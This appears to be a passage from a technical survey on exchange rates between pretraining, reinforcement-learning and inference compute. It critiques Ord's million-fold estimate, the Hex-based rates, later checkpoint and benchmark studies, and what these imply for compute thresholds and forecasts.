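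## How later work converts one kind of compute into another

Several later arguments assume a constant exchange rate in their calculations. The boldest calculation is in Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 paper that revises an essay from the month before. He concludes that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining (the main training, on text) would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, so the million-fold increase is his estimate of what one generation's progress would take if it came from reinforcement learning alone.

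### From a hundred to a million

Ord reaches this figure in four steps:

1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raises a reasoning model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%.
2. Getting the same rise from reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times as much of it. That is 4 OOM instead of 2, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many OOM as inference for the same gain.
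3. Pretraining with 100 times the compute is worth as much as 1,000 times the inference, or 3 OOM of inference for 2 OOM of pretraining. Ord cites Jones and Villalobos and Atkinson for this.
4. Doubling those 3 OOM of inference gives 6 OOM of reinforcement learning, a factor of a million.

The AIME figures come from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, one for training compute and one for inference compute. Each graph covers a roughly 100-fold range of compute. On the inference graph, the score rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per order of magnitude. Ord found a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and for several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He notes that for some other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

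On the reinforcement learning graph, the score rises only from about 33% to 66% over 2 OOM, or 16.5 points per OOM. A later graph, which follows o1 and then o3 through 4 OOM of reinforcement learning, shows a rise from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per OOM. At these slopes, going from 20% to 80% takes 4,300 or 7,400 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord rounds this up to 10,000, which is reasonable for numbers read off a graph, but without the rounding his final figure of a million would be 280,000 or 640,000.

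Comparing finished models gives a rough check of the two-to-one rule. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens (half an OOM) to match o3, as the rule predicts. But o3 may have started from a better base model, in which case reinforcement learning contributed even less than the comparison suggests. Ord also points out that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 used ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. He infers that tenfold increase from the pattern, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

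### The rate between pretraining and inference

The figure of 1,000 in the third step doesn't follow from Jones's measurement. In Hex, Jones found that ten times the training compute replaced 15 times the compute per move. A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore replaces 15 × 15 = 225 times the compute per move, or 2.35 orders of magnitude. Doubling that gives 4.7 orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning, a factor of about 50,000.

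The later fit to the Hex data by Villalobos and Atkinson gives two different answers, depending on how well the programs play:

- For weak players, 1 OOM of training replaces 1.6 OOM of inference. Two OOM of training replace 3.2 OOM, or about 1,600 times the inference. Doubling this gives 6.4 OOM of reinforcement learning, a factor of 2.5 million.
- For strong players, 1.6 OOM of training replace 1.1 OOM of inference, or 0.69 OOM per OOM of training. Two OOM of training replace 1.375 OOM, or about 24 times the inference. Doubling this gives 2.75 OOM of reinforcement learning, a factor of about 600.

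| Source of the rate | OOM of inference per OOM of training | Inference worth 100 times the training | Reinforcement learning worth 100 times the training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hex, strong players | 0.69 | 24 times | about 600 times |
| Hex, Jones | 1.18 | 225 times | about 50,000 times |
| Ord's figure | 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| Hex, weak players | 1.6 | about 1,600 times | 2.5 million times |

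The result varies by a factor of more than 4,000, using data from a single board game. Doubling the number of orders of magnitude squares the inference factor and any error in it. Ord's figure of 1,000 is 4.4 times Jones's 225, so his figure of a million is 20 times what Jones's rate implies.

Ord's figure of 1,000 has support elsewhere. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, on tasks with sequential reasoning, 2 to 3 OOM of inference could replace about 2 OOM of training. Ord's figure is the top of that range, and the bottom would give 10,000 times more reinforcement learning instead of a million. In a February 2025 essay published by Forethought, Ord himself gave a range of 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining for each OOM of inference. By the same steps, that range gives 10,000 to 100 million times more reinforcement learning.

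The answer for language models could fall outside the range of the Hex figures. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking gave a rate of 1.5 to 2.1 after allowing for model size, which would put the final figure between 1 million and 250 million. The lowest Hex figure is probably the least relevant, because it comes from programs that played almost perfectly.

The conversion also mixes two ways of counting inference. The Hex rates compare the compute per move of a smaller and a larger network, whereas OpenAI's graph shows a single model thinking for longer. A compute-optimal model with 100 times the training compute is about ten times larger, so it uses ten times as much compute per token. If both models normally write answers of the same length, the smaller one needs 1,000 times the larger one's inference compute to match it, which is 10,000 times its own normal amount.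 Doubling those 4 OOM to 8 gives a factor of 100 million. This correction multiplies every figure in the table's last column by 100, so it matters as much as the choice of exchange rate.

Nobody has observed a substitution this large on one test. At 30 points per OOM, 1,000 times more inference would add 90 points on AIME, so a model would have to start below 10% and keep improving at that rate almost to a perfect score. The figure of a million combines slopes measured over shorter ranges and depends on those slopes continuing.

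### Whether reinforcement learning is really so inefficient

In February 2026, Epoch AI published a reply questioning the 10,000-fold figure for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, that the slopes rest on few data points, and that developers had probably found better methods since o1 and o3.

The missing numbers are the least serious problem, because a slope depends only on relative compute. Ord's November paper marks relative compute on the axes of its version of the o1 graphs, confirming that both cover a factor of 100.

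The shortage of data is harder to overcome. All the training curves come from one company and one mathematics competition. Ord argues that other companies' reasoning models perform about as well as OpenAI's, which suggests that nobody's reinforcement learning scales notably better. But companies can reach similar scores with very different amounts of compute, and they rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning they used.

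Epoch AI cites an experiment as evidence of better methods. In it, a newer form of reinforcement learning improved at more than twice the slope of an older one called GRPO. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the result may not hold at their scale. If OpenAI's slope did double, though, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would help about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's factor of a million would shrink to 1,000. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training cost.

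Epoch AI agrees with much of the rest of Ord's argument. When a model can solve a task by thinking for longer, extra inference usually seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning. Epoch AI even thinks Ord may underestimate the gains from inference, because he mostly counts longer reasoning and leaves out methods such as choosing the best of many answers.

The two sides differ more about how long high inference costs will last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only a factor of about three over those eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about five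 per year. At the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, because very small models probably can't have strong general abilities, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of models trained to imitate larger ones. Falling costs don't change the exchange rate between training and inference compute at any one time. They make inference cheaper, but they should also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because much of its compute is inference used to generate attempts at problems.

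### Models that haven't learned to reason

If 100 times more inference has the same effect as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, a developer should be able to skip the reinforcement learning and use more inference. In an online discussion of Ord's essay, one reader applied this to xAI's Grok 4, which probably received at least 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as some earlier version of the same model. By Ord's rule, that earlier version should match Grok 4 with 100 times as much inference. The reader doubted that it would, because reinforcement learning also raises the level at which extra inference stops helping.

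Ord replied that he had already allowed for this, and that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making longer chains of thought useful. He was disputing the idea that reinforcement learning could let developers avoid the rising cost of inference.

This answer supports his view about costs, but it means the conversion isn't a general rule. If a model needs the training before it can use 100 times more tokens, those tokens can't replace the training. The rule is also meaningless for a model with no reinforcement learning, since 10,000 times zero is zero. At best, it applies to models that already reason well, and only while their scores are still rising with longer output.

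Readers also questioned Ord's explanation for the shallow slope. He had linked it to how little a model learns from each attempt in reinforcement learning, which he estimates provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But being less efficient by a constant factor of 10,000 only moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic graph. For the curve to be less steep, reinforcement learning has to become less efficient as it goes on.

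Ord accepted the point. The reader who raised it had suggested longer answers as one possible cause, and Ord worked out how much they could explain. While DeepSeek trained R1, the model's average answer grew steadily from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If gains depend on the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope.

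That explains why reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, but Ord's factor of a million implies three times as many (six compared with two). The reader who raised the problem guessed that the ratio was between 1.5 and 2, which would make 100 times more pretraining worth 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. This guess doesn't depend on Hex, and it also suggests that developers could improve the slope by controlling the length of answers during training.

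### What the million is used for

Ord uses the figure to argue that reinforcement learning can't deliver another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, developers could multiply it without adding much to total training compute. In his example, a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase.

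At that point, a million times more reinforcement learning would take about 500,000 times the total training compute. Ord says a million, which ignores the half that goes to pretraining. He calculates that the million-fold increase would require five new data centres for every chip in the one that trained Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity. At the strong-player rate from Hex, total compute would increase about 300 times. Pretraining compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and at that pace a 300-fold increase takes three and a half years, while a 500,000-fold increase takes eight. The claim that such a jump is out of reach for the foreseeable future therefore depends on the exact rate.

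Ord's more modest claim is that once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, further gains from it require a large increase in total compute. This follows from adding the two amounts together and doesn't depend on the exchange rate between pretraining and inference. In his October essay, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability, from a further tenfold increase. The November paper allows for one or two, from a 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

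Ord uses the same conversion in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), where he suggests that companies might divide compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference in a ratio of 3:1:2. Each gets a share proportional to how much it improves capability per doubling. If 2 orders of magnitude of pretraining are equivalent to 3 of inference or 6 of reinforcement learning, the gains per doubling are in that ratio.

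This advice depends much less on the exchange rate than the million does, because here the rate enters as a plain number instead of an exponent. Using the strong-player rate from Hex changes the ratio to about 1.4:1:2, which lowers pretraining's share from a half to just under a third. Using the weak-player rate instead raises the share from a half to 52%. A planner who needs only a rough split can therefore work with an uncertain rate.

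Epoch AI's argument that developers should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference is robust for the same reason. It assumes a rate of 1, but the rates from Hex would put training's share between 41% and 62%. One kind of compute would exceed the other by a factor of ten only if the rate were below 0.1 or above 10. A bigger problem for the argument is that developers may have exhausted the known ways of exchanging one for the other, in which case there is no local rate to balance.

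In the same discussion thread, Ord said he expected the boost to AI progress from more compute to roughly halve, with appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. This forecast is a judgement about all three kinds of scaling, and he did not derive it from the figure of a million.

### Limits on training compute

The February 2025 essay on AI governance turns the exchange rate into a formula:

effective OOM = OOM of pretraining + 0.7 × OOM of inference

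In Ord's example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference, the formula adds 2.8 OOM. The model is then equivalent to one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Forethought's version of the essay rounds to 10²⁷. At the ends of Ord's range, 0.5 and 1, the equivalent training compute would be 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ FLOP.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Under Ord's range, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need 10 to 100 times the inference to match one trained at the EU threshold, and 100 to 10,000 times to match one at the California threshold. The exact rate determines how much inference is needed, but the argument holds for any rate in the range.

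The span over which inference can replace training matters more than the rate. If extra inference stops helping after replacing half an OOM of training, the model can't reach either level, however favourable the rate is up to that point. Villalobos and Atkinson thought combined techniques could usually replace 2 to 3 OOM, which would be enough for both. Ord acknowledges that many techniques plateau, but points out that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI without plateauing. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how far either could get with more inference alone.

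Ord's conclusion became milder during 2025. A heading in the February essay refers to "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds. By October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) says that inference scaling complicates this strategy but that the thresholds needn't be abandoned. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems are still likely to be above the threshold. A regulator could add a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, or test what models can do with a generous inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla later examined the problem with data from current models.

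### Arguments about inequality and growth

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that developers with huge budgets will eventually have little advantage over those with small ones, because each further increase in compute reduces loss by less, while better hardware and algorithms help everyone. In the paper's formula, the gap between a developer with a fixed budget and one whose budget grows about 3.6-fold a year peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks.

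The paper uses the 2023 exchange rate only to answer the objection that big companies could escape these diminishing returns by moving from training to inference. Under the paper's one-for-one exchange, inference has the same diminishing returns as training. At a rate of 1.5, returns to inference would diminish even faster, since ten times the inference compute would match only 4.6 times the training compute. If all the growth in spending went into inference at that rate, the formula would put the peak at about 3.7 years instead of 3.3, and the gap would still close.

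The argument therefore doesn't depend on the exact number, but it does assume that inference acts like more training of the same kind. The paper acknowledges that inference might bring qualitatively different abilities, and if better-trained models can also make use of far more inference, rich developers could keep their lead for longer.

Epoch AI draws a conclusion about economic growth from the same trade-off. Epoch AI's model starts from the fact that a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Let T be training compute, I the total inference compute, and c the OOM of inference that 1 OOM of training replaces. Running twice as many copies doubles output, so output is proportional to I. Ten times the training allows each unit of output to use 10^c times less inference. Together, these assumptions make output proportional to

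I × T^c

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c). With c = 1, roughly the value Epoch AI takes from its earlier work, output quadruples. It grows by a factor of 3.2 with the strong-player rate from Hex and 6.1 with the weak-player rate. Output more than doubles for any c above zero, so returns are increasing for every positive c, but their size depends on its value.

The effect is stronger in Epoch AI's simplified economy, where AI systems make the chips they run on. Each time the stock of chips doubles, the stock's growth rate is multiplied by 2^c, which is between 1.6 and 3 with the Hex rates. Growth accelerates in every case, but any forecast of timing from this model would depend heavily on c. The model assumes that chips never wear out and that the economy puts all its output into making more chips.

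The exchange's limited span is less of a problem here than for compute thresholds. Epoch AI shows that the result holds even if the exchange works only while the ratio of T to I stays between two fixed limits, because a growing economy can increase both together. The result does require the exchange to keep working as T grows, until more training no longer improves performance on the task. It also requires that inference can still be reduced, which is impossible for a Hex program that already searches only one position.

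### Forecasts of gains after training

Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for SaferAI, extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how fast tools, fine-tuning and other additions improve a model after its main training. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a model might become after its developer releases it or someone steals it, since other people can keep adding improvements the developer never tested.

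The forecast depends on how fast compute-equivalent gains accumulate. As an invented example, if additions multiplied a stolen model's effective training compute by 3 each year, it would have the equivalent of 27 times its original training compute after three years, or 1,000 times if the yearly factor were 10. The forecast also depends on how well different additions combine, which the survey's data mostly can't show.

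Eli and Joel call their estimates very rough and conclude that the existing data are insufficient. They recommend running new experiments on combinations of improvements, and testing dangerous abilities directly instead of averaging compute-equivalent gain over many tasks. An average could be badly misleading because an improvement that barely helps with most tasks might help a great deal with the one that matters for safety.

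## How well the estimates stand up to testing

Most calculations that use an exchange rate take it from Jones's Hex programs or from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 judgements. Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 study is the broadest check since then, and it uses newer language models and shares no data with either source.

### Comparing current models

Ruiloba Portilla took scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many subjects) and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the runs into bands half an order of magnitude (OOM) wide by training compute, and into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote. He then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands, which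 gives a curve of score against tokens for each training-compute band.

Models with more training compute did better at every token budget. When the models were grouped by half-year of release instead, newer ones scored higher for the same number of tokens, and the curve levelled off in every period. The number of tokens at which scores peaked mostly grew over time, but the steepness of the curves showed no consistent trend.

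The levelling off is weaker evidence than it looks, because each point on a curve comes from a different set of models, not from one model given more and more tokens until it stopped improving. A model may write long answers because it is struggling. The average of the ten best scores also tends to be higher in a band with 50 models than in a band with 12 equally good ones. If few models write extremely long answers, the curve could flatten for that reason alone.

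He estimated the exchange rate from the number of tokens at which each curve crosses 70% on GPQA Diamond. With about 10²⁵ FLOP of training, the curve crosses at 111,300 tokens, and with a tenth of that training compute, it crosses at 1.6 million. The token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 10^1.16, so the rate is 1.16 rather than the 1.4 he states.

Token counts also don't measure inference compute directly, because larger models use more compute per token. If both groups followed compute-optimal training, the less-trained models would be about three times smaller and use about a third of the compute per token, so they would need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.65 OOM. But few current models follow compute-optimal training. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models differ ninefold in training compute but only 1.4-fold in active parameters, and that size ratio would give a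 rate of about 1.0.

The width of the bands adds more uncertainty. Two half-OOM bands that start one OOM apart can contain models whose training differs by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM, so the rate in tokens could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 before any correction for size. Agreement with Villalobos and Atkinson adds little support, because many rates would fall within the range he takes from them, 1 to 2 OOM of inference for about 1 OOM of training, although a rate of 0.65 would not.

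The comparison may also be between ordinary models and reasoning models. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the token counts cover a whole run of the test, the more heavily trained models generated at most about 560 tokens per question, which leaves little room for long reasoning. The less-trained models generated 14 times as many, and they may have been able to use those tokens only because of reinforcement learning that the others lacked.

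On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about one OOM more tokens than models in the next band up. That suggests a rate of about 1, but the count includes only the tokens a model generates, and much of the compute on this test goes into processing the documents.

### Release dates and developers

The groups differ in more than training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that scores 70% on GPQA Diamond is probably a recent one from a capable developer, whereas a model trained with ten times the compute may have reached that score earlier with worse methods. If so, better training methods account for some of the apparent effect of extra tokens.

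In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public training recipe and each year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or roughly 0.27 orders of magnitude a year.

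If the less-trained models in the GPQA comparison were a year newer than the others, better methods would make up 0.27 OOM of the one-OOM gap in training, and the extra tokens would replace only 0.73 OOM. The rate in tokens would rise from 1.16 to 1.6. If the less-trained models were a year older, it would fall to 0.9. These figures extrapolate from tiny models, tested on fairly easy questions, to models trained with at least 100,000 times as much compute, so they show only that a year's difference in release date could change the rate noticeably.

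The training figures also have gaps. Epoch AI counts the compute for a model's main and later training, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating such data took about a quarter of the compute budget for the main training. Distillation leaves a similar gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Such models appear to need little training, so comparisons that include them overstate how well inference can replace it.

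Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges most of these problems. He calls the shortage of data the main limitation, notes that the training figures for most closed models are estimates with wide error bars, and describes his rate as a snapshot.

### The two gpt-oss models

Comparing two models from one developer removes much of the confounding. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 5.5 × 10²³ and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Users can set both to low or high reasoning effort.

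The larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but the gains from extra tokens varied widely. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's gain was 5.15 times the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, where a model uses tools to handle customer-service requests, the smaller model gained more. These are gains per tenfold increase in tokens. Ruiloba Portilla describes them as gains per token, but he calculated them on a logarithmic scale.

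Differences like this matter because an exchange rate is the gain from an OOM of training divided by the gain from an OOM of inference. Suppose ten times the training adds 12 points. The rate is 1.2 if ten times the tokens adds 10 points, but it rises to 6, Villalobos and Atkinson's cut-off, if the extra tokens add only 2. On SciCode, the rate would differ about fivefold depending on which of the two models' inference slopes was used.

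The factor of 5.15 is uncertain because each slope comes from two measurements, one at low effort and one at high effort. If the small model gained 1 point and the large one 5, an error of one point in the small model's gain could halve the ratio or make it infinite.

The larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks, though the order didn't match exactly. These data seem to contradict Ruiloba Portilla's own conclusion that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks. If a model with less training gains less from each extra token on hard tasks, it needs more tokens to catch up, which makes inference a worse substitute for training on those tasks. On easier tasks, the larger model may simply have had less room to improve.

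### Checkpoints of one training run

A cleaner test compares a model with its own checkpoints, the copies of its parameters that developers save throughout training. An early checkpoint has the same size, developer and kind of data as the finished model, so each token takes the same compute and inference can be compared fairly by counting tokens. If a checkpoint with a tenth of the training needs 15 samples to match one answer from the finished model, the exchange rate is 1.18.

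This design has a bias of its own, because a checkpoint from partway through training is probably worse than a model trained specifically for the smaller budget. Developers usually make the adjustments to the parameters smaller towards the end of training, which improves the model, and the checkpoint was saved before that stage. The developer also chose its size for a longer run.

*FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) used this design to decide when to stop training. The method fits a curve to the checkpoints so far to predict the finished model's accuracy. It then tests the current checkpoint with one, two and four samples, and estimates how many samples would match that prediction. Training stops if that number is small enough and further checkpoints bring no improvement.

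Their best result is for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the programming test HumanEval. A checkpoint with 7.6% of the training, given eight samples, scored 0.45 points higher than one answer from the finished model. That saves 92.4% of the training compute, or 85.5% after counting the samples that the method itself draws during training. Eight samples are 0.9 OOM of inference, so the exchange rate is 0.8 by the first figure and 1.1 by the second. (The paper doesn't calculate exchange rates. All those in this part are worked out here from its results.)

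Estimates from neighbouring checkpoints differ considerably, as the paper's comparison with ordinary early stopping shows. With eight samples, a checkpoint with 6.7% of the training scored 1.4 points below the finished model's single answer. One with 30% of the training beat it by only 0.2 points, which would make the rate 1.7. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 0.45-point lead is less than one problem. Searching many checkpoints for one that does well also tends to select one that scored well by chance.

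TinyLlama is also a favourable case. By the paper's count, it saw about 2 trillion tokens, or 1,800 per parameter, which is 90 times the compute-optimal ratio. Even the early checkpoint had seen about 140 per parameter. Much of the saving probably comes from skipping training that would have helped little. If so, the method is partly another way to undo overtraining.

The same paper gives results for three Pythia models after 80,000 and 143,000 training steps, with up to 64 samples. Training for 143,000 steps used 1.8 times as much compute, or 0.25 OOM more. The table shows how many samples the earlier checkpoint needed to match the finished model's pass@8, as a multiple of 8. These values are interpolated between the published points.

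| Pythia model | Samples, HumanEval | Exchange rate, HumanEval | Samples, GSM8K | Exchange rate, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.6 times | 1.7 | 1.02 times | 0.04 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.8 times | 1.0 | 1.00 times | 0 |
| 6.9 billion | 1.7 times | 0.9 | 1.10 times | 0.2 |

The HumanEval rates are close to the usual estimates, and they get worse as the target rises. To match the largest finished model's pass@32, the earlier checkpoint needed twice as many samples, a rate of 1.2. The AlphaCode fit and Levi's theory both predict this worsening, though different outcomes on a few problems could change the result.

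The highly favorable GSM8K rates mean very little, because nearly doubling the training or increasing model size sevenfold barely changed these models' scores on word problems. With eight samples, the fully trained 1-billion-parameter model solved 11.2% of the problems and the 6.9-billion-parameter model solved 13.2%. Many of the correct answers may be lucky guesses at small whole numbers, in which case extra samples don't replace training at all.

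The table compares multi-sample scores only with each other because the paper's single-answer scores are inconsistent with them. At 80,000 steps, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 8.5% on HumanEval with one answer but 6.5% with four samples, so the two scores can't come from the same sampling method. Amer and colleagues highlight that this checkpoint reached 8.84% with eight samples, beating the finished model's single-answer score of 6.7%, but the checkpoint's own single-answer score of 8.5% was already higher than the finished model's.

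### What happens when someone has to pick an answer

Nearly all of these results count a problem as solved if any sample is right. The exception comes from a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters, tested at several points in its additional training on mathematics. After 50 billion tokens of this training, it scored 15.05% on MATH-500 with one answer per problem. After 10 billion, it scored 19.35% when a verifier chose among 16 samples, but no single method of choosing among four samples got it above 12.9%. Making up for a fivefold cut in the additional training therefore took between 4 and 16 samples, a rate between 0.9 and 1.7.

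All the scores in this test are multiples of 1/93, so it apparently covered 93 problems rather than 500. The gap between 18 problems solved and 14 could easily be due to chance. With one answer per problem, the checkpoint at 30 billion tokens solved only 7, while the one at 10 billion solved 12. The fivefold cut also leaves out the compute used to train the Llama model that the developers started from, which is most of the total. The same applies to the paper's result on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the checkpoints come from a short round of fine-tuning.

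Amer and colleagues also work out how much use a model can get before the extra inference cancels the saving. If r is the share of the training that remains and λ is the factor by which inference grows, the limit in generated tokens is

6(1 − r)/(λ − 1) × (training tokens)

The 6 in the formula should be a 3, because a training token takes about 6N FLOP and a generated one about 2N. Their largest figure, 70 billion answers, also assumes that extra inference adds only 20% to the compute for each answer, far less than eight samples would add. With eight samples, r at 0.145 and the corrected formula, the limit for the TinyLlama result is about 730 billion tokens, or about 700 million answers of 1,024 tokens. That is ample for a small laboratory but not for a popular chatbot.

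The experiments say nothing direct about large models, since the largest one with checkpoints from its main training had 6.9 billion parameters.

### Whether the reference curve is stable

Compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) are comparable only if the curve of plain models' scores against training compute stays roughly the same. But the curve moves when training methods improve, by an amount that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found, for example, that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a made-up example in which mixtures of experts are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary models at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

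The measured gain can therefore depend on the training budget at which methods are compared. In another of Davidson's hypothetical cases, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, using better methods. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 3. If the company instead tries the new methods at the 2025 budget, the resulting model matches one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the old methods, a gain of 2.5. Davidson thinks the difference is small when companies compare models a few months apart. The estimates of how much training compute inference can replace compare models over much longer periods and wider ranges of compute, so his conclusion is less reassuring for them.

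A technique's CEG falls when performance rises more steeply with training compute, even if the technique helps as much as before. If a technique and ten times the training compute each add 10 points, the CEG is 10. If better methods later make ten times the training compute add 20 points, while the technique still adds 10, the CEG falls to 3.2.

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text from its own code that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower values mean better predictions.

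In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that two straight lines fit the data best. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

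The chart shows release dates rather than training compute, so it doesn't prove that the relation between compute and loss has changed. Raschka says he would still love to see the version with FLOP. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that much of the sudden fall is catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its main training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with a lot of unused compute available.

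Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also raises doubts about the measurement. He notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. He reports that Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but says OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small.

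The flat part of the chart is a problem for the older estimates under either reading. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in log-perplexity, though GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and is far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which log-perplexity does not capture.

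Using total training compute doesn't solve the problem, because compute spent on reinforcement learning can have a very different effect from compute spent on the main training. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this took one fifth as much compute as the main training, which raises the total by only 0.08 OOM. No curve fitted to ordinary models would predict a 61-point gain from that increase. Ordinary and reasoning models therefore need separate curves, and the estimated value of an OOM of training applies only to models built in the same way.

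METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which may explain why loss breaks from its trend while two capability indexes do not. An article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), describes this as a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is correct, the exchange rate varies between model generations.

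### How many independent datasets there are

The six documents that have done the most to put the techniques on one scale are by Jones, Villalobos and Atkinson, Davidson and colleagues, Ho and Berg, Ord, and Ruiloba Portilla. They share much of their evidence, which falls into about nine groups.

| Data | Used by |
| --- | --- |
| Hex programs | Jones; Villalobos and Atkinson; Ord |
| Chinchilla training runs | Villalobos and Atkinson |
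| Pruned image networks | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| AlphaCode | Villalobos and Atkinson; Davidson and colleagues |
| PaLM and Minerva | Villalobos and Atkinson; Davidson and colleagues |
| GPT-3, and systems built on it or compared with it | Davidson and colleagues |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | Ho and Berg; Ord |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Ho and Berg; Ord |
| Artificial Analysis test runs | Ruiloba Portilla |

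Only four of these sets include models with different amounts of training and test each model at several levels of search, sampling or reasoning: Hex, AlphaCode, Minerva and the Artificial Analysis runs. Hex is a board game. AlphaCode and Minerva both come from Google's laboratories in 2022, and their curves differ on whether performance levels off with unlimited sampling. The Artificial Analysis runs are a collection of results from unrelated models rather than an experiment.

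The similarity between Ord's exchange rate and Villalobos and Atkinson's doesn't confirm either estimate, because Ord took his partly from theirs and both used Jones. Ruiloba Portilla's result is independent but imprecise. Separate experiments such as *Large Language Monkeys* and the Pythia checkpoints add new data, and some give rates near 1, but they mostly measure whether at least one sample is correct.

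### Who discloses enough to repeat the tests

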